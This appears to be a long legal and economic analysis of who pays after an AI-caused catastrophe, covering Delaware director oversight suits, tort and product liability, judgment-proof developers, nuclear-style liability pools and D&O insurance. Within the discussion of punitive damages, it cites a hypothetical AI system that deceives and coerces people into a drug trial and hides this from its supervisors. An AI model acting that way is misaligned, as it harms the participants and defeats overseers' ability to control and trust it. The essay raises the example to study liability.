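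Someone hospitalized after an AI-assisted attack on a power grid is neither the company nor a shareholder. Buying a share wouldn't help her recover for her injuries, because she would then be suing over the company's loss. She can sue the developer in tort, the branch of law that compensates people for wrongful injuries. She could generally sue a director in tort only for that director's own part in causing the injury, not merely for sitting on the board.

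Delaware judges take this boundary seriously. Delaware Litigation's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Duties of Blockholder Directors* (2026) describes a ruling that directors owe their duties to the company and its stockholders as a whole. In *Guilbeau v. Footprint International Holdco*, Laster (2026) noted that a packaging company's board had referred to its duties to "stakeholders", a word that usually includes employees, customers and neighbours. He thought this suggested "a less-than-perfect understanding" of whom the directors served.

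### Damages for the victims

Harm to outsiders can still become a loss for the company. In 2019 Facebook, now Meta, agreed to pay the Federal Trade Commission $5 billion over its handling of users' personal data. In a suit that did not include the users as parties, shareholders later asked Mark Zuckerberg and other defendants to reimburse the company $8 billion, a sum that included the fine. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the two sides announced a settlement on the trial's second day, shortly before Zuckerberg was due to testify.

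After an AI disaster, the developer's largest cost could be the damages it owes to victims. To win a negligence claim, victims would have to show that the developer took less than reasonable care and that this caused their injuries. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that American courts require reasonable care, which may be more than customary care. In 1932 a court faulted a tugboat's owner for not providing a working radio receiver, although tugboats commonly went without one, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. A developer therefore can't defend itself just by showing that it tested its models as thoroughly as its rivals did.

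Kierans and colleagues also argue that voluntary standards, such as the federal guidance on managing AI risk, can matter in a negligence case. Non-binding guidance didn't help the SolarWinds shareholders, but the victims of an attack might use it to win damages from the company. Winning would not prove that the board acted in bad faith, because a jury can find a company careless even when its directors acted honestly. In that case, the company can't recover its loss from them.

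Product liability focuses on the product more than on the maker's conduct. Victims have to show that the product was defective, often by pointing to a safer design the maker could have used. But this law developed for physical goods, and courts have been reluctant to apply it to information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who had relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court refused to treat the book's contents as a product, although it said aeronautical charts were different because pilots use them as technical tools.

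A chatbot's recipe for a toxin resembles the encyclopedia, while an AI agent that breaks into a hospital's network by itself looks more like a faulty machine. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a companion chatbot proceed where they concerned the app's design, but not the ideas it expressed. Under that approach, a missing safety filter might count as a defect even if the model's words don't. Product liability is mostly state law, so one ruling can't settle the question nationwide.

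European law is clearer. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It lets courts presume a defect or a causal link in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the directive, and it applies only to products that reach the market after that date. A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped victims prove causation in negligence cases, but the European Commission abandoned it in early 2025.

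Causation may be the hardest thing to prove. If a terrorist used the model, the developer will argue that the terrorist caused the deaths. A deliberate crime can break the chain of causation, but this argument is weaker if the developer should have foreseen the crime. Frontier developers' safety frameworks discuss biological attacks at length, which could help show that such an attack was foreseeable. The victims would also have to show that the attack would have failed, or done less damage, without the developer's carelessness. That is difficult if the attacker also had textbooks and a rival developer's model.

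Under nuclear law, according to Kierans and colleagues, a plant's operator remains liable for harm that third parties cause if the plant's security was inadequate. They think AI companies should be similarly responsible for misuse. American tort law has no such general rule for AI developers.

### The company's other losses

To fine a developer, a regulator has to prove that the developer broke a particular rule, so there may be no fine if the developer followed the rules and a disaster happened anyway. The size of a fine depends more on the statute than on the number of victims. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a large developer. The EU AI Act caps them at 3% of worldwide turnover for providers of general-purpose models, which would be about $12 billion for Alphabet based on its 2025 revenue.

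**Lost customers.** Shareholders would need to show that customers left because of the incident and estimate the lost profit. The directors could blame a rival's better model or a weak economy. Customers might not leave at all, since a model that helped a stranger build a weapon may still be good at writing their software. A cyberattack could even increase demand for AI that defends computer networks.

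The company would have emergency costs of its own, because it would have to investigate the incident, hire lawyers, repair its safeguards and perhaps retrain the model. It can prove these costs with invoices, but the directors would argue that some of the work was due anyway. Only the extra spending counts as a loss, and it may be small compared with the harm to outsiders.

A government order to withdraw a model could cost a developer most of its revenue. Shareholders suing the directors over that loss would have to show that the order resulted from their own board's failure. If a rival's model caused a disaster and the government then suspended every frontier model, a careful developer would lose as much as the rival, but its directors would not be responsible. A government also needs legal authority to issue such an order. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can order a developer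 to withdraw a general-purpose model. California's SB 53 does not require developers to hold a licence that the state could revoke.

These losses can add up quickly. Boeing had lost billions of dollars before its shareholders sued. But Boeing made the aircraft that crashed, and airlines and regulators could ground the planes. A developer whose model gave a criminal some useful advice might escape most of the consequences.

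### Three thousand deaths and a $40 million loss

Suppose a small group uses a frontier model to plan the release of a toxin, and 3,000 people die. The developer's safety staff had told the directors three times that the model's filters were easy to defeat. The directors never discussed the warnings, and one wrote in an email that he didn't want to know. A plaintiff could hardly hope for stronger evidence that the directors acted in bad faith.

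The victims' families sue the developer and lose because they can't prove that better filters would have prevented the attack. The attackers had obtained equivalent help from another company's model. California fines the developer $1 million for missing a reporting deadline. The company spends $30 million on lawyers and $9 million on new filters, and its customers stay.

The US Department of Transportation values the prevention of one death at roughly $13 million when it assesses safety rules. At that figure, the deaths alone amount to a public loss of $39 billion. The company's loss is $40 million, about a thousandth as much, and that is the most its shareholders could seek from the directors, however badly the directors behaved. Shareholders might not recover even that. The directors could argue that the filters were worth buying anyway and that the missed deadline had nothing to do with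 the warnings they ignored. If the company earned $500 million by releasing the model before the filters were ready, they might also argue that it made a net gain.

The gap between the company's loss and the public's depends on tort law. If the families had won full compensation, the company's loss would have risen towards the public's, at least until the company ran out of money. An oversight claim can shift some of the company's loss to its directors, but only loss that tort law, regulators or customers have already imposed on the company.

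### Shareholders' other investments

A shareholder might try to close the gap by counting losses to their other investments. Large investors own shares in thousands of companies, so a disaster that barely hurt the developer could still devastate their portfolios. James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, made a similar argument about harms that Meta was allegedly already causing. His complaint drew on reports that the company's own research had found Instagram made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls, and that Meta chose not to act because young users were vital to revenue. Meta told shareholders it had spent $5 billion on safety, but it spent $44 billion buying back its own shares in 2021.

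McRitchie's case rested on who owned Meta. Institutions, most of them broadly diversified, held 75% of its publicly traded shares in June 2023, whereas Zuckerberg's fortune was concentrated in Meta. McRitchie argued that the directors had enriched Meta at the expense of the wider economy, on which diversified investors depend. He proposed a pilot programme for "systemically significant" companies as a fallback if the court would not apply his rule to every company. Rick Alexander ran The Shareholder Commons, a group that helped with the suit. In *Decision on Lawsuit Against Facebook Will Decide How Companies Measure Financial Success*, he argued that judging success one company at a time makes companies use resources inefficiently and hurts the whole economy.

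In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Laster (2024) dismissed the suit. He held that directors owe duties to their shareholders as investors in that one company. The point was so basic, he thought, that earlier Delaware courts had felt no need to state it. "Fish don't talk about water," he wrote. He took harm to outsiders seriously but thought corporate law was the wrong way to address it, because Delaware is a small state and companies that disliked a strict rule could incorporate elsewhere. He preferred regulation, which Delaware law supports by treating directors as disloyal if they knowingly break the law for profit.

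Laster also relied on an objection from two law professors, Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, that what is good for a portfolio may be bad for society. If competing companies all cut output and raised prices, investors who owned every one of them would gain while customers lost. The objection is weaker for a catastrophe, which would hurt investors along with everyone else, but it still partly applies to frontier AI. Investors with shares in every developer might want them all to slow down, which could make the models safer but could also look like a cartel. A portfolio's value also reflects only financial effects, and an attack that killed thousands of people in a poor country might hardly affect the stock market.

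John Armour and Jeffrey Gordon had made a more developed version of the argument in *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value* (2014), after the financial crisis. When a very large bank fails, the damage spreads through the economy and lowers the value of its diversified shareholders' other holdings. Managers who maximise the bank's share price may therefore take risks that most of its owners would reject. Armour and Gordon proposed changes to executives' pay and tougher personal liability for the directors and officers of such banks. A frontier developer could create the same conflict if its models put the whole economy at risk.

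Their article argues for changing the law, whereas McRitchie mainly claimed that the law already protected diversified investors. Laster pointed out that even Gordon's later work doesn't say directors owe duties to such investors. *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), a reply to the ruling that seems to be by Gordon himself, accepts that a court can't force a board to consider shareholders' portfolios, but objects that companies already do so in practice. Diversified investors encourage each company to take more risk because they can absorb one failure. Boards that accept this preference could equally respect the same investors' dislike of risks that spread through the economy.

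No appeal court appears to have reviewed the McRitchie ruling. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Delaware Chancery Weighs In on Maximizing Shareholder Value* (2024) called the court's answer "provisional", but the Court of Chancery quoted the ruling as authority in July 2026 (Greco and Guarnera, *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, 2026). A frontier developer's shareholders would therefore probably lose if they sued over damage to their other investments.

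### What a board may do for outsiders

Laster wrote that directors can and should consider harm to society when judging what will make the company valuable in the long run, since a company that becomes a "pariah" won't prosper. The business judgment rule would protect a board that delayed a dangerous model for that reason. Founders can go further and write a duty to diversified investors into the company's charter, and Laster drafted sample clauses for doing so.

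Anthropic's directors have even more freedom because the company is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with other interests. The July 2026 ruling confirmed that directors with this duty need not put the highest price for shareholders first, even when control of the company changes hands. But under the statute, the balancing requirement creates no duty to the people affected by the company's conduct, so someone injured by a model can't sue to enforce it.

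Boards may not use this freedom much. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, predicts that OpenAI and Anthropic will move towards maximising profit despite structures designed to prevent it. Both companies limited shareholders' influence, but they depend on scarce researchers and on large technology companies, many of which have a stake in future profits. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 but reinstated him within days under pressure from Microsoft and OpenAI's employees.

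## What could be recovered after a catastrophe?

If the victims of an AI disaster can't win compensation, the developer may lose too little to make an oversight claim worth bringing. In a larger disaster, victims might win far more than the developer owns, and they would bear whatever it couldn't pay. Suing the directors would barely reduce that shortfall, because most directors have far less money than the company they oversee.

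### The judgment-proof problem

A company is judgment-proof if it has too few assets and too little insurance to pay for the harm it may cause. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that such a company has too little reason to be careful. Someone with $30,000 treats causing $100,000 of harm to others the same as causing $30,000, because he loses everything either way. For the same reason, an electric utility with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and then spend too little on running it safely.

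Three quantities are enough to express the problem:

- *p* is the probability that the disaster happens in a given year.
- *H* is the harm it does, in dollars.
- *A* is the value of the developer's assets that victims could actually collect.

The expected harm is *pH* a year. The developer's expected payment is *p* × min(*H*, *A*), where min means the smaller of the two amounts. The expected payment equals the expected harm as long as the developer can pay in full, but once *H* exceeds *A*, a larger *H* no longer increases the payment.

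Suppose the yearly probability of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, the harm is $10 trillion and victims could collect $1 trillion. The expected harm is then $1 billion a year, but the developer's expected payment is at most $100 million, and only if victims win every case and collect all the available money. All three starting numbers are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, though the harm is not outlandish. *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.

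Suppose a safety measure costs $80 million a year and halves the probability of the disaster. It would reduce expected harm to the public by $500 million a year but save the developer only $50 million a year, so a developer that cared only about money wouldn't buy it. A measure that cut the harm from $10 trillion to $2 trillion without changing the probability would save the developer nothing.

Shavell found that the problem is milder where companies pay only for negligence. If courts treated the $80 million measure as reasonable care, buying it would free the developer from the whole $100 million of expected liability, not just half. But courts would have to know what reasonable care requires. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, doubts they would ask the right question. When a driver hits someone, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether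 the trip was worth the risk. Weil therefore argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that a developer taking every well-established precaution would probably escape liability, even if nobody knew how to make its model safe.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, objects that Shavell's model counts only a company's current assets and ignores the future profits it could lose. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. He thinks other pressures, such as the race for market share, distort developers' decisions at least as much.

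### What a developer's assets would fetch

A developer with a market value of $1 trillion does not have $1 trillion that victims could collect. Its share price mostly reflects the profits investors expect, and a disaster could destroy those profits by driving away customers or leading a government to withdraw the model. Victims can take only what the company owns, not its shareholders' own money, and lenders with a security interest in its data centres would have first claim on those.

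A young AI company's assets are mostly algorithms, its brand and the knowledge of its staff. Trout points out that these are hard to turn into cash after a default. California doesn't enforce non-compete agreements, so researchers could immediately leave for a rival. The company's most valuable asset might be the model that caused the disaster, and a government might forbid anyone to buy it.

In 2025 Trout considered whether developers could absorb an unexpected liability of $20 billion, which he took to be the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, enough to pay. Many start-ups would probably have gone bankrupt. OpenAI and Anthropic might have survived by raising more capital, but only if their investors didn't panic.

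When Trout wrote, Anthropic was earning about $2 billion a year. It has since reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). A $20 billion judgment is therefore less likely to ruin it now, but $20 billion is only 0.2% of the $10 trillion in the example. If victims could collect only $100 billion from a developer with a market value of $1 trillion, the developer's expected payment would fall from $100 million a year to $10 million.

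### If the company survives

A large developer could lose several billion dollars and stay in business, and its shareholders could then sue the directors in the usual way. Such a suit would probably recover only a small part of the loss. The Walmart suit, for instance, recovered about 4% of what the company had agreed to pay over opioids.

A merger could end such a suit before it recovered any money. In *Lewis v. Anderson* (1984), the Delaware Supreme Court held that shareholders who lose their shares in a merger generally lose the right to continue a derivative suit. The claim passes to the buyer along with the company's other property. The buyer then decides whether to sue directors it has just negotiated with and has often promised to indemnify. This rule ended the claims against Massey's directors.

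A developer weakened by an AI incident would be an obvious takeover target for a rival or a large investor. Shareholders could keep their suit after a merger if the directors had agreed to the merger merely to end the suit, but that is hard to prove when the company needed a rescuer. If the shareholders received shares in the buyer, they could try to sue through it, but they would have to show that the buyer's board couldn't fairly decide whether to bring the claim.

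Shareholders might also argue that the directors sold the company too cheaply because the buyer paid nothing for the claim. The Court of Chancery accepted this kind of argument in *In re Primedia* (2013), where the claim was large compared with the price of the whole company. The argument would rarely help a frontier developer's shareholders, because directors and their insurers could pay only a tiny fraction of the price of a company worth hundreds of billions.

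### If the company goes bankrupt

When a company files for bankruptcy, its oversight claim against directors becomes part of the bankruptcy estate, the pool of assets available to creditors. Either a trustee or the company's managers, supervised by the court, then decide whether to sue. Shareholders lose control of the claim and are paid last from any money recovered. Victims who have won damages from the company are creditors, so money recovered from directors could reach them. If the company is insolvent but has not filed for bankruptcy, creditors can bring a derivative suit under the Delaware Supreme Court's 2007 ruling in *North American Catholic Educational Programming Foundation v. Gheewalla*.

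Bankruptcy removes some of the obstacles that shareholders face. A trustee already controls the claim, so it doesn't matter whether the old directors could have judged it fairly. The trustee also has the company's records and doesn't have to request them under section 220. But the trustee's claim is no better than the company's was, so the trustee still has to prove bad faith.

The California utility PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, two months after its power lines started the fire that destroyed the town of Paradise. The bankruptcy plan created a $13.5 billion trust for victims of this and earlier fires, and gave the trust the company's claims against former directors and officers. The trust settled those claims in 2022 for $117 million, which added less than 1% to the victims' fund.

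The directors' share would shrink further in a larger disaster. Suppose victims win $500 billion, the estate has $50 billion for them, and the directors and their insurers can find $500 million. The victims would receive 10 cents on the dollar without the directors' money and 10.1 cents with it. A very rich director could add more, and Trout put Musk's fortune at about $374 billion in 2025. But founders hold much of their wealth in shares of the companies they run, which would be worth little or nothing if those companies went bankrupt.

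A court can order directors to pay far more than they have. In 2022 a Tokyo court ruled for shareholders of TEPCO, which owned the Fukushima nuclear plant, and ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen, then roughly $95 billion. They could have paid only a tiny fraction of it. An appeal court overturned the order in 2025 because it thought the executives could not have foreseen such a large tsunami.

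### If the courts don't survive

Weil points out that nobody would be left to sue over human extinction. A smaller catastrophe could still stop the courts from working. In either case *A* is effectively zero, so the expected payment is zero however large *H* is. A government guarantee would not help, because, as Trout (2024) observes in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, governments are also judgment-proof against existential risks.

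Lawmakers could also limit liability after a disaster that left the courts intact. Eleven days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States enacted a law that capped the airlines' liability at their insurance cover. The law also offered victims public compensation if they gave up most of their rights to sue. Congress might similarly protect an AI developer that it considered essential to the economy or the armed forces. That would reduce the company's loss and therefore any claim against its directors.

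A developer's payment may therefore rise with the harm, level off and eventually fall. The threat of damages is weakest for the worst disasters. Shavell suggested extending liability to other parties who can control the injurer, such as a parent company, but this works only to the extent that they have assets to lose. Directors control the company but usually have few assets compared with the harm, so making them liable as well still leaves the threat weakest for the worst disasters.

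### Charging for catastrophes that nearly happened

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes making developers pay before a catastrophe, while they still can. If a model did limited harm in a way that suggested it could easily have caused an uninsurable catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages for the larger risk.

His main example is an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. A jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion. Divided among the 100 participants, that would give each of them $20 million in punitive damages.

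Weil writes about companies' incentives rather than directors' liability, but his proposal would make an oversight claim much more useful. The company would lose $2.01 billion instead of $10 million, and the company, its shareholders and the courts would still exist. If the directors had ignored repeated warnings that the system deceived people, the shareholders would have a substantial loss to recover.

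The law would have to change before victims could usually recover punitive damages. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, acknowledges that these damages normally require malice or recklessness, which victims could seldom prove, but he thinks state courts or legislatures could drop that requirement. The size of the awards is a harder problem, because the US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would satisfy the constitutional right to due process. The punitive award in Weil's example is 200 times the compensatory damages, and an ordinary statute can't override the Constitution.

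Trout also doubts that courts could estimate the risk consistently. If the jury had put the chance of catastrophe at 0.002% instead of 0.2%, the punitive damages would have been $20 million instead of $2 billion. Developers might decide that good lawyers were a more reliable investment than safety research. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk relies on some estimate of its size, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. Juries do have that advantage over regulators who must set rules in advance, but they could rarely tell from one failure which of those two percentages was closer to the truth.

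The proposal also relies on near misses being far more common than catastrophes. Weil calculates that if there were 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages could account for harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. With Trout's limit of $20 billion, that would be up to $20 trillion, but if there were only ten near misses per catastrophe, it would be at most $200 billion.

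Developers might also learn to prevent the small failures without making a catastrophe less likely, as Weil concedes in a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*. He would base the damages largely on how closely the two risks are connected, so that a developer pays most for a small harm whose prevention would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe. Courts would then have to estimate that connection as well as the risk itself.

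van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, had given tort law a smaller role, mainly to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and calls liability "actively perverse" in some respects. Society relies heavily on developers to discover the dangers of their own models, and a developer that expects to pay for known dangers has a reason not to look for them.

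Weil (2026) puts more weight on compulsory insurance in a later version, *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. An insurer that has to pay for accidents has good reason to inspect a developer's safety measures and to charge more for dangerous practices. But Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that insurance can weaken a company's incentive to be careful when insurers can't observe how much care it takes.

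Weil accepts that insurers would be unable to pay the full damages in the most extreme catastrophes, so their premiums would not reflect those risks. For larger harms, he suggests sharing the cost among developers or with the government, as the United States does for terrorism insurance. He still supports punitive damages for near misses.

### How nuclear operators share the cost

American nuclear operators already share the cost of large accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each plant site must carry $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. The insurance and contributions, with a 5% surcharge on the contributions, provide about $16.3 billion for each accident, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Owners pay at most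 $24.7 million per reactor a year, so collecting their full contributions would take nearly seven years.

In exchange, the Act caps the industry's liability at that total. Operators must also give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation. A similar rule for AI could help victims who would otherwise lose their cases on causation. It would also bring the developer's loss closer to the public's, but only up to the cap. Above the cap, Congress would decide whether to provide more money.

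No American accident has come near the limit. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 cost insurers about $71 million, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Fukushima, where three reactors released radiation, has cost the public more than $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service puts the limit for a similar American disaster at $47.8 billion. Critics regard the limit as a subsidy because operators don't pay the full cost of the worst accidents they might cause.

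Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, nevertheless takes the Act as a model for AI. Only the developer would be liable, up to a cap, and it would have to carry insurance to cover that liability. Weil rejects the cap, which he thinks makes sense for compensating victims quickly but not for preventing catastrophes. Regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but no one can yet write rules that would do the same for an arbitrarily capable AI system. Kierans and colleagues point out that a cap on liability does not limit the harm itself.

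Friedman proposes a pool without the low cap. If a developer couldn't pay for all the damage from a catastrophe, the other frontier developers would cover the rest, and the riskier ones would pay more. Each company would have a financial reason to watch its rivals. However, a company's directors would not be liable for its contribution unless their own bad faith had caused the loss.

The nuclear pool has 95 reactors, and an accident at one might leave the others still selling electricity. An AI pool might have only half a dozen members, and a catastrophe that bankrupted one of them would probably damage the rest just when they had to pay.

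## Who pays when directors are sued?

Directors rarely pay for oversight failures with their own money. Large companies buy directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance, and insurers funded the best-known oversight settlements. This insurance protects directors from ruin, but it is also the main source of money that shareholders can hope to recover. By 2026, some insurers had started to exclude AI-related claims from this coverage.

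### Three kinds of cover in one policy

A typical D&O policy at a public company combines three kinds of cover:

- Under Side A, the insurer pays directors and officers directly when the company doesn't reimburse them, for instance because it is insolvent or because the law forbids it.
- Under Side B, the insurer repays the company for money it has spent reimbursing them.
- Under Side C, the insurer covers the company itself, usually only against securities claims, in which investors allege that the company misled them.

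If a developer's model disabled several hospitals' networks and cost the company $4 billion in settlements, investors might sue the company and its directors for exaggerating the model's safety. The company would pay the directors' lawyers and claim the money back under Side B of its directors' and officers' insurance. It would claim its own part of any settlement with the investors under Side C. Other shareholders might bring a derivative suit alleging that the directors ignored warnings. The company could pay the directors' lawyers in that suit too, but it couldn't pay the settlement, so the directors would need Side A. If the company had gone bankrupt, they would probably need Side A for their lawyers as well.

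The company normally pays the first few million dollars of a claim under Sides B and C. Side A usually has no such deductible, so a director whose company has collapsed is covered from the first dollar.

### Why the company can't pay the settlement

Section 145 of Delaware's corporation statute treats derivative suits differently from other suits. If an investor or a customer sues a director, the company may reimburse the director's legal fees, settlement and any judgment, provided the director acted in good faith. In a derivative suit, the statute authorises the company to reimburse only expenses, which are mainly legal fees. Lawyers generally read this as a bar on reimbursing settlements and judgments, because directors pay these to the company itself. If directors paid $100 million and the company reimbursed them, the company would recover nothing and would still have the lawyers' bills.

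The company can pay directors' legal bills during the case if they promise to repay the money if they turn out not to be entitled to it. Directors who win are entitled to recover their costs from the company. Directors who lose an oversight case have acted in bad faith, so they normally have to pay their own costs.

But the same section lets a company buy insurance against liabilities that it could not reimburse itself. The company still funds part of its own recovery, since it pays the premiums. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's S-1 discloses rising costs for directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance. Still, most of the money in any one large settlement comes from outside the company, so a derivative suit can leave the company better off.

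### How the money runs out

Every policy has a limit, and few insurers will risk more than about $25 million on one company's board. A large company therefore stacks policies from many insurers into what brokers call a tower. Each insurer pays only after the claims have used up the policies below its own. Companies rarely publish their limits, but totals of $100 million to $300 million are common among the largest. Wells Fargo's insurers paid $240 million to settle a single derivative case, so the bank must have had at least that much cover.

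Legal fees count towards the limit, so the longer a case runs, the less insurance money is left for the shareholders to win. Other suits over the same incident draw on the same tower of policies. Many companies therefore add policies at the top that provide only Side A cover, which neither the company nor investors suing it can use up. The better ones also pay if an insurer lower down goes bankrupt or wrongly refuses to pay.

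Suppose the developer in the hospital case has $200 million of combined cover and another $100 million of Side A cover. Legal fees come to $40 million, and the investors' securities suit settles for $120 million. That leaves $40 million of the combined cover, or $140 million including Side A. The company lost $4 billion, so its shareholders can still get at most 3.5% of the loss from insurers.

### Why both sides prefer to settle

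D&O policies exclude deliberate fraud, deliberate crime and usually wilful violations of the law. Under most policies at large companies, these exclusions apply only after the court in the suit against the director has found such conduct and no appeal is left. Until then, the insurer has to keep paying for the defence. A settlement ends the case without such a finding, so the insurer pays the settlement too.

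Settling before final judgment can preserve a director's insurance coverage, even after a court has found fraud. After a trial in 2015, the Delaware Court of Chancery found that David Murdock, who ran the fruit company Dole, had defrauded its shareholders in a buyout. Murdock settled before the court entered a final judgment. In *RSUI v. Murdock* (2021), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the policy's fraud exclusion did not apply because there was no final judgment, and that Delaware's public policy does not forbid insuring directors against liability for fraud.

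The exclusions would affect some losing boards more than others. Directors who never asked about safety might have acted in bad faith without committing fraud or knowingly breaking a statute, so their insurers might have to pay even after a final judgment. The claim is easiest to prove against directors who weighed California's $1 million fine against $500 million of revenue and then approved an illegal release. But a final judgment against them would fall squarely within an exclusion for wilful violations, so their insurers would be the least likely to have to pay.

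Suppose shareholders have an even chance of winning $4 billion from that lawbreaking board at trial, and the directors own $60 million between them. If the insurers can refuse to pay after a final judgment, the shareholders' expected recovery at trial is 0.5 × $60 million, or $30 million. A settlement could bring the shareholders up to $140 million. The directors would also prefer to settle, because they would pay nothing themselves.

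An insurer might pay less by refusing to settle and waiting for a verdict. But in many states, an insurer that unreasonably rejects a settlement within its policy limit may have to pay the whole judgment, even the part above the limit. Shareholders also have more reason to risk a trial if one of the defendants is a billionaire, because they could collect a large judgment without any insurance.

### What insurers have paid

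The following settlements ended large oversight suits. The year is when the parties reached or announced the agreement.

| Company | Subject | Amount | Who paid | Directors' personal payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo (2019) | Accounts opened without customers' consent | $240 million | Insurers | None reported |
| Boeing (2021) | 737 MAX crashes | $237.5 million | Insurers | None reported |
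| Meta (2025) | Misuse of users' data | $190 million | Insurers | None reported |
| Walmart (2024) | Opioid prescriptions | $123 million | Insurers | None reported |
| AmerisourceBergen (2025) | Opioid distribution | About $111 million | Insurers | None reported |

AmerisourceBergen's settlement came from a suit over opioids, which Laster dismissed in 2022 and the Delaware Supreme Court revived a year later. A separate suit over the company's syringe pharmacy recovered no damages.

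The settlement amounts vary much less than the losses behind them. The 737 MAX crisis cost Boeing roughly $20 billion, more than six times what Walmart agreed to pay over opioids, yet the settlement of the suit against Boeing's directors was only about twice as large as the one for Walmart's. Insurance limits may largely explain this, but the strength of each case must have mattered too, and five settlements are too few to separate the two explanations.

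The Meta case came closest to testing whether a court would make very rich defendants pay. Shareholders alleged that directors had failed to stop repeated violations of Facebook users' privacy, then overpaid the Federal Trade Commission to protect Mark Zuckerberg from personal liability. The second allegation is about favouring one person over the company, so the case was about more than oversight.

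Bloomberg Government's *Meta Investors Settle Suit With Zuckerberg, Other Officials* (2025) reported that the $8 billion claim had settled a day after the trial began in July 2025. The amount remained under seal until November. Insurance Journal (2025) then reported that the directors' insurance would pay $190 million, all of it to Meta, and that the company denied wrongdoing. Insurance Journal calculated the recovery at 3%, because the shareholders had sought at least $7 billion. The court approved the settlement in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026).

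Zuckerberg could have paid the entire $8 billion himself. His wealth may have made the shareholders' threat of a trial more credible, but the settlement cost him nothing. Outlook Business' *Meta Directors, Including Mark Zuckerberg, Agree to $190 Mn Settlement* ranks the $190 million payment among the largest ever in a Delaware derivative suit.

At Wells Fargo, individuals lost money, but not through the shareholders' settlement. The bank's board cancelled or took back tens of millions of dollars in pay awarded to its former chief executive, John Stumpf, and another senior executive. A federal regulator later fined Stumpf $17.5 million. The outside directors who had overseen both executives paid nothing.

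### How often outside directors have paid

*Outside Director Liability* (Black, Cheffins and Klausner, 2006) is the standard study of this question, old but unusually thorough. The researchers looked for every case since 1980 in which an outside director of an American public company had personally paid damages or legal fees. Because public records don't show who funded most settlements, the researchers searched court opinions, regulators' announcements and the press, then telephoned people likely to know. They interviewed senior partners at 24 law firms that represent plaintiffs and 67 that mainly represent defendants or insurers, as well as executives at eight insurers and seven insurance brokers.

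The researchers found 13 cases in about 25 years in which outside directors paid with their own money. By comparison, investors filed 3,239 federal securities suits against public companies between 1991 and 2004 alone. The researchers thought they might have missed a few older cases, but probably not many. Several times someone told them that an outside director had paid, but other sources showed that an insurer had covered the payment or that the person was a manager.

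Ten of the 13 cases involved what Black and colleagues call oversight failures, but none of the ten was a derivative Caremark oversight claim. Eight were securities cases. In another, a bankrupt company's creditors sued for breach of the duty of care. The last was *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), in which shareholders sued Trans Union's directors for selling the company without informing themselves properly. The case settled for $23.5 million, but the company had only $10 million of D&O insurance. The buyer paid the difference and asked each director to give $135,000 to charity. Delaware then passed the statute that allows exculpation clauses.

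Trans Union was the only solvent company among the ten. At the others, directors paid because the company had collapsed and their insurance was missing, too small or in dispute. The largest payments followed the frauds at WorldCom, a telephone company, and Enron, an energy trader. WorldCom's twelve outside directors paid $24.75 million between them, and ten of Enron's paid $13 million, although there was no evidence that any of them had knowingly taken part in the fraud. The New York pension fund that led the WorldCom suit insisted that the directors pay personally, as a warning to other boards.

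Black and colleagues conclude that outside directors with good insurance face a serious risk only in a "perfect storm", when the company is insolvent, the likely damages exceed what it and its insurers can pay, investors have a strong securities claim, and the people most to blame are rich enough to be worth pursuing. Directors can also run out of money for lawyers. If their company is bankrupt and they don't have enough insurance, they may pay to settle even a baseless claim because winning would cost them more.

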